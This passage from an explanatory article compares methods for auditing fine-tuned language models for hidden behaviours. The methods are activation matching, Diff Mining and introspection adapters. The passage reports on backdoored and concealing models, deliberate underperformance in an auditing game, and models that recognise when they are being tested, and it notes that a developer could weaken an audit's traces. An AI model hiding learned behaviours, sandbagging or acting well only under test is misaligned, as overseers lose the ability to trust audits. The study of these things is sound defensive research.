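The ranking could not reveal the memorised string, because an arbitrary string has no related prompts. The top-ranked groups of prompts were requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks. But the suspect model didn't descend from the reference, Llama 2's official chat model, and two chat models with separate training will differ in how they refuse such requests anyway. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary drift, but acknowledge that they have no formal way to distinguish the two. Running the same test on a harmless chat model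 trained separately from Llama 2 would help distinguish them.

#### Unfamiliar text

The reference learns to match the suspect only on prompts like those in its training set. On other text, the two may differ just because the training didn't cover it. In a side experiment, Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model write 512 short texts without a prompt and ranked them. The only text about Harry Potter ranked second, but a string of digits and a piece of arithmetic ranked first and third.

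A ranking also always has a top, even for a harmless model. If the scores of 518 groups followed a bell curve, we would expect the highest to be about three standard deviations above the average. One suspect was trained to favour redistribution when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. The groups that the researchers highlight for it scored between 2.8 and 3.1, so an auditor looking at any one of them would have had little reason for suspicion. (The ranking as a whole still did much better than chance, at 0.62 compared with 0.31.)

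One remedy would be to repeat the procedure with a harmless fine-tuned model in place of the suspect model and discount any prompts that rank high for both. Nobody has yet measured how often the method flags harmless models.

The choice of reference model also matters. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the reference for two Qwen backdoors, with an extra trained layer to convert between activations of different widths, the scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, with chance at 0.28. They advise against using the method to certify that a model is safe. A developer who anticipates such a test can weaken the trace it relies on, although in the one case the researchers tried, the backdoor also became unreliable.

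### Comparing output scores

An auditor who can see a model's output scores but not its activations can still use Diff Mining, Kocher and colleagues' method of counting the tokens that fine-tuning boosts most. The method requires scores for the whole vocabulary and a reference model that uses the same tokens. They suggest using 1,000 texts, the first 30 tokens of each, and the 100 largest score increases at each position.

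One test of Diff Mining used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from an auditing game, in which researchers hide something in a model for others to find. Researchers had trained the model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models (the models that score answers during training) prefer, and then to conceal them. One belief was that recipes score better with chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Using ordinary web text, Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. "AI" was among the 100 tokens with the largest increases at about 60% of positions, "Kotlin" (a programming language) at 15% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. A token chosen at random would be among them at 0.1% of positions or less.

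These words only suggest what to investigate. An auditor who sees "chocolate" still doesn't know what the model does with chocolate, or why. Kocher and colleagues matched the words to beliefs on a list they already had, and some matches are loose, such as "Tech" for a belief about discussions of technology. Ordinary words such as "for" and "in" also appeared at 7% to 8% of positions, about as often as "calcium" and "copper", which the researchers matched to a belief about chemical elements.

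The choice of text also mattered here. With multilingual text, many colour words appeared, which fits a belief that answers in Spanish score better if they mention a colour. With maths problems, the word "odds" appeared, which fits a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor using only English web text would have missed both.

When fine-tuning covers several subjects, a single list mixes them together, so Kocher and colleagues also used a standard technique for finding topics in documents to group tokens that rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments, one group was mostly about baking and another about programming. A third consisted almost entirely of words in capitals from the headings of the training documents, which is a real effect of the training but not one an auditor would care about.

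*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) aims to recover memorised training text word for word by contrasting the two models as they generate output. The recovered text would be more useful than a topic word to an auditor who needs to know exactly what a model learned.

### Models that describe their own fine-tuning

Another approach is to train a model to describe how fine-tuning changed it. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 fine-tuned copies of one base model. Each copy brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, only if the prompt began with a secret code. They then trained a single LoRA adapter on 4,660 of the copies. The training objective was for each copy, with the adapter attached, to name its topic when asked what it had learned.

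On the 100 remaining copies of Qwen3-4B, the answers scored 4.76 for similarity to the true topic, on a scale from 1 to 5. When another model guessed the topic from the copies' replies to 20 ordinary questions, its guesses scored 1.38. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

Like a reused SAE, the adapter depends on shared coordinates. Its fixed matrices work in copies it was not trained on, which is further evidence that copies of one base model represent what they learned in compatible ways.

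Goel and colleagues found that an adapter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 at describing copies trained on news stories, and an adapter trained on news did no better on hidden topics. When they trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, none of the 100 test copies of any of the five base models gave the right code. They suggest that a model can report a behaviour just by starting to produce it, whereas reporting a trigger requires working backwards from whatever detects the trigger. Activation-matched fine-tuning, by contrast, identifies the prompts that matter but not what the model does in response.

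More varied training gave better results. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built nearly 700 fine-tuned copies with eight kinds of behaviour and trained adapters on most of those kinds. They also rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones. They then tested the method on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to disclose them. An auditing agent with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examines a model's internals.

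That lead of six points is modest, and the scoring was generous. The agent made ten guesses per model and succeeded if any of them was right, so it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that false positives are common. On a model without any of the behaviours used in training, the adapter tends to describe those behaviours anyway.

They also tested nine models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but otherwise behaved normally. The adapter led to a correct description at least once for seven of them, although the descriptions covered the willingness to comply and never mentioned the cipher.

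Shenoy and colleagues' third test used the same 52-belief model as Kocher and colleagues. The model admitted to 16 of the beliefs with the adapter and 2 without it. Diff Mining also found about a third of the beliefs, but a sentence admitting to a belief is far more informative than the word "chocolate". The model never said that its overall aim was to please reward models, whereas "AI", at the top of Diff Mining's list, at least hints at that theme.

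| Method | Access to the suspect | What else it needs | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Activations at every layer | A trusted model, preferably from the same family, and a training run for each suspect | Prompts on which the suspect behaves unusually inside |
| Diff Mining | Output scores for the whole vocabulary | A reference with the same tokens | Words related to the training |
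| Introspection adapters | Weights, to attach the adapter | Hundreds of labelled copies of the same base model, built once | Descriptions in sentences, some of them false |

Diff Mining is a sensible first step when the auditor has a suitable reference, because it takes little compute and needs no training. Introspection adapters are worth the initial effort for a company that has to check many copies of one base model, such as those its customers fine-tune. Activation-matched fine-tuning is the better choice when the auditor is worried about a behaviour that appears only on rare prompts, or has no access to the suspect model's exact base model.

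Most of these tests use behaviours that researchers planted. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies the harder case of changes nobody planted, which a developer would face when checking its own model.

### Comparisons in published audits

The best-documented use by a laboratory is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* from September 2025. The model often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, so it might have behaved well only because it recognized the test. Anthropic studied how the model's internals had changed during training and compared its outputs with those of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.

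The output comparison used a method from Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, which exaggerates the difference between two models while one of them writes:

amplified scores = new scores + α (new scores − old scores).

Setting α to −1 gives the old model, 0 gives the new one, and 1 goes the same distance again beyond the new one. At 1, the model was quicker to say that a scenario seemed designed to pressure it. It also became blunter, sometimes opening with an offer of a "reality check". Anthropic attributes the bluntness to training against flattery. These changes show which way the model's behaviour had moved, but not that the real model would ever go that far.

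For the internal comparison, Anthropic looked for SAE latents that had become more active on tests of misalignment as training went on. It found four, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Rationalism and AI safety". To test whether these latents affected behaviour, the researchers steered the model away from each of them and from ten other directions they had found in different ways.

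Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved on 100 prompts that offered a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence. Suppressing some of the 14 directions raised the misbehavior rate to at most 8% or 9%, while suppressing ten random latents equally strongly left it at zero. This control makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect.

With the most effective suppression, the model misbehaved on 9% of these prompts, compared with about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic emphasises that the suppressed model still behaved better, but 100 prompts are too few to distinguish these rates. Stronger evidence comes from 50 prompts about sabotaging research, where suppression raised misbehaviour to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. On a third set, about financial crime, the suppressed model's misbehaviour stayed at zero.

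The experiments showed that directions related to recognising tests influenced the model's behaviour in some tests. They also gave good evidence that this recognition didn't account for all of the model's improvement. They did not show which part of the training had strengthened the four latents, and Anthropic couldn't rule out that some of the directions mixed recognising a test with behaving well. The researchers had also chosen the steering strengths by trial and error. Because they were investigating one suspected problem, their results provide little evidence about whether training had introduced others.

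Later reports show that it is hard to find the internal cause of a change in behaviour. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on how the last stages of training affected "transgressive actions". The blogger bigsnarfdude writes in *Split Personality* that scores for cheating on tasks and for overeagerness rose, that deception hardly changed, and that Anthropic had difficulty tracing these shifts to internal mechanisms.

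For outside evaluators, the most informative evidence comes from auditing games, where someone knows the right answer. In one game that the UK's AI Security Institute took part in, a team examined five models to work out which were deliberately underperforming, and on which tests. Two were underperforming and three were harmless decoys. Kocher and colleagues report that the team classified only one of the five correctly.
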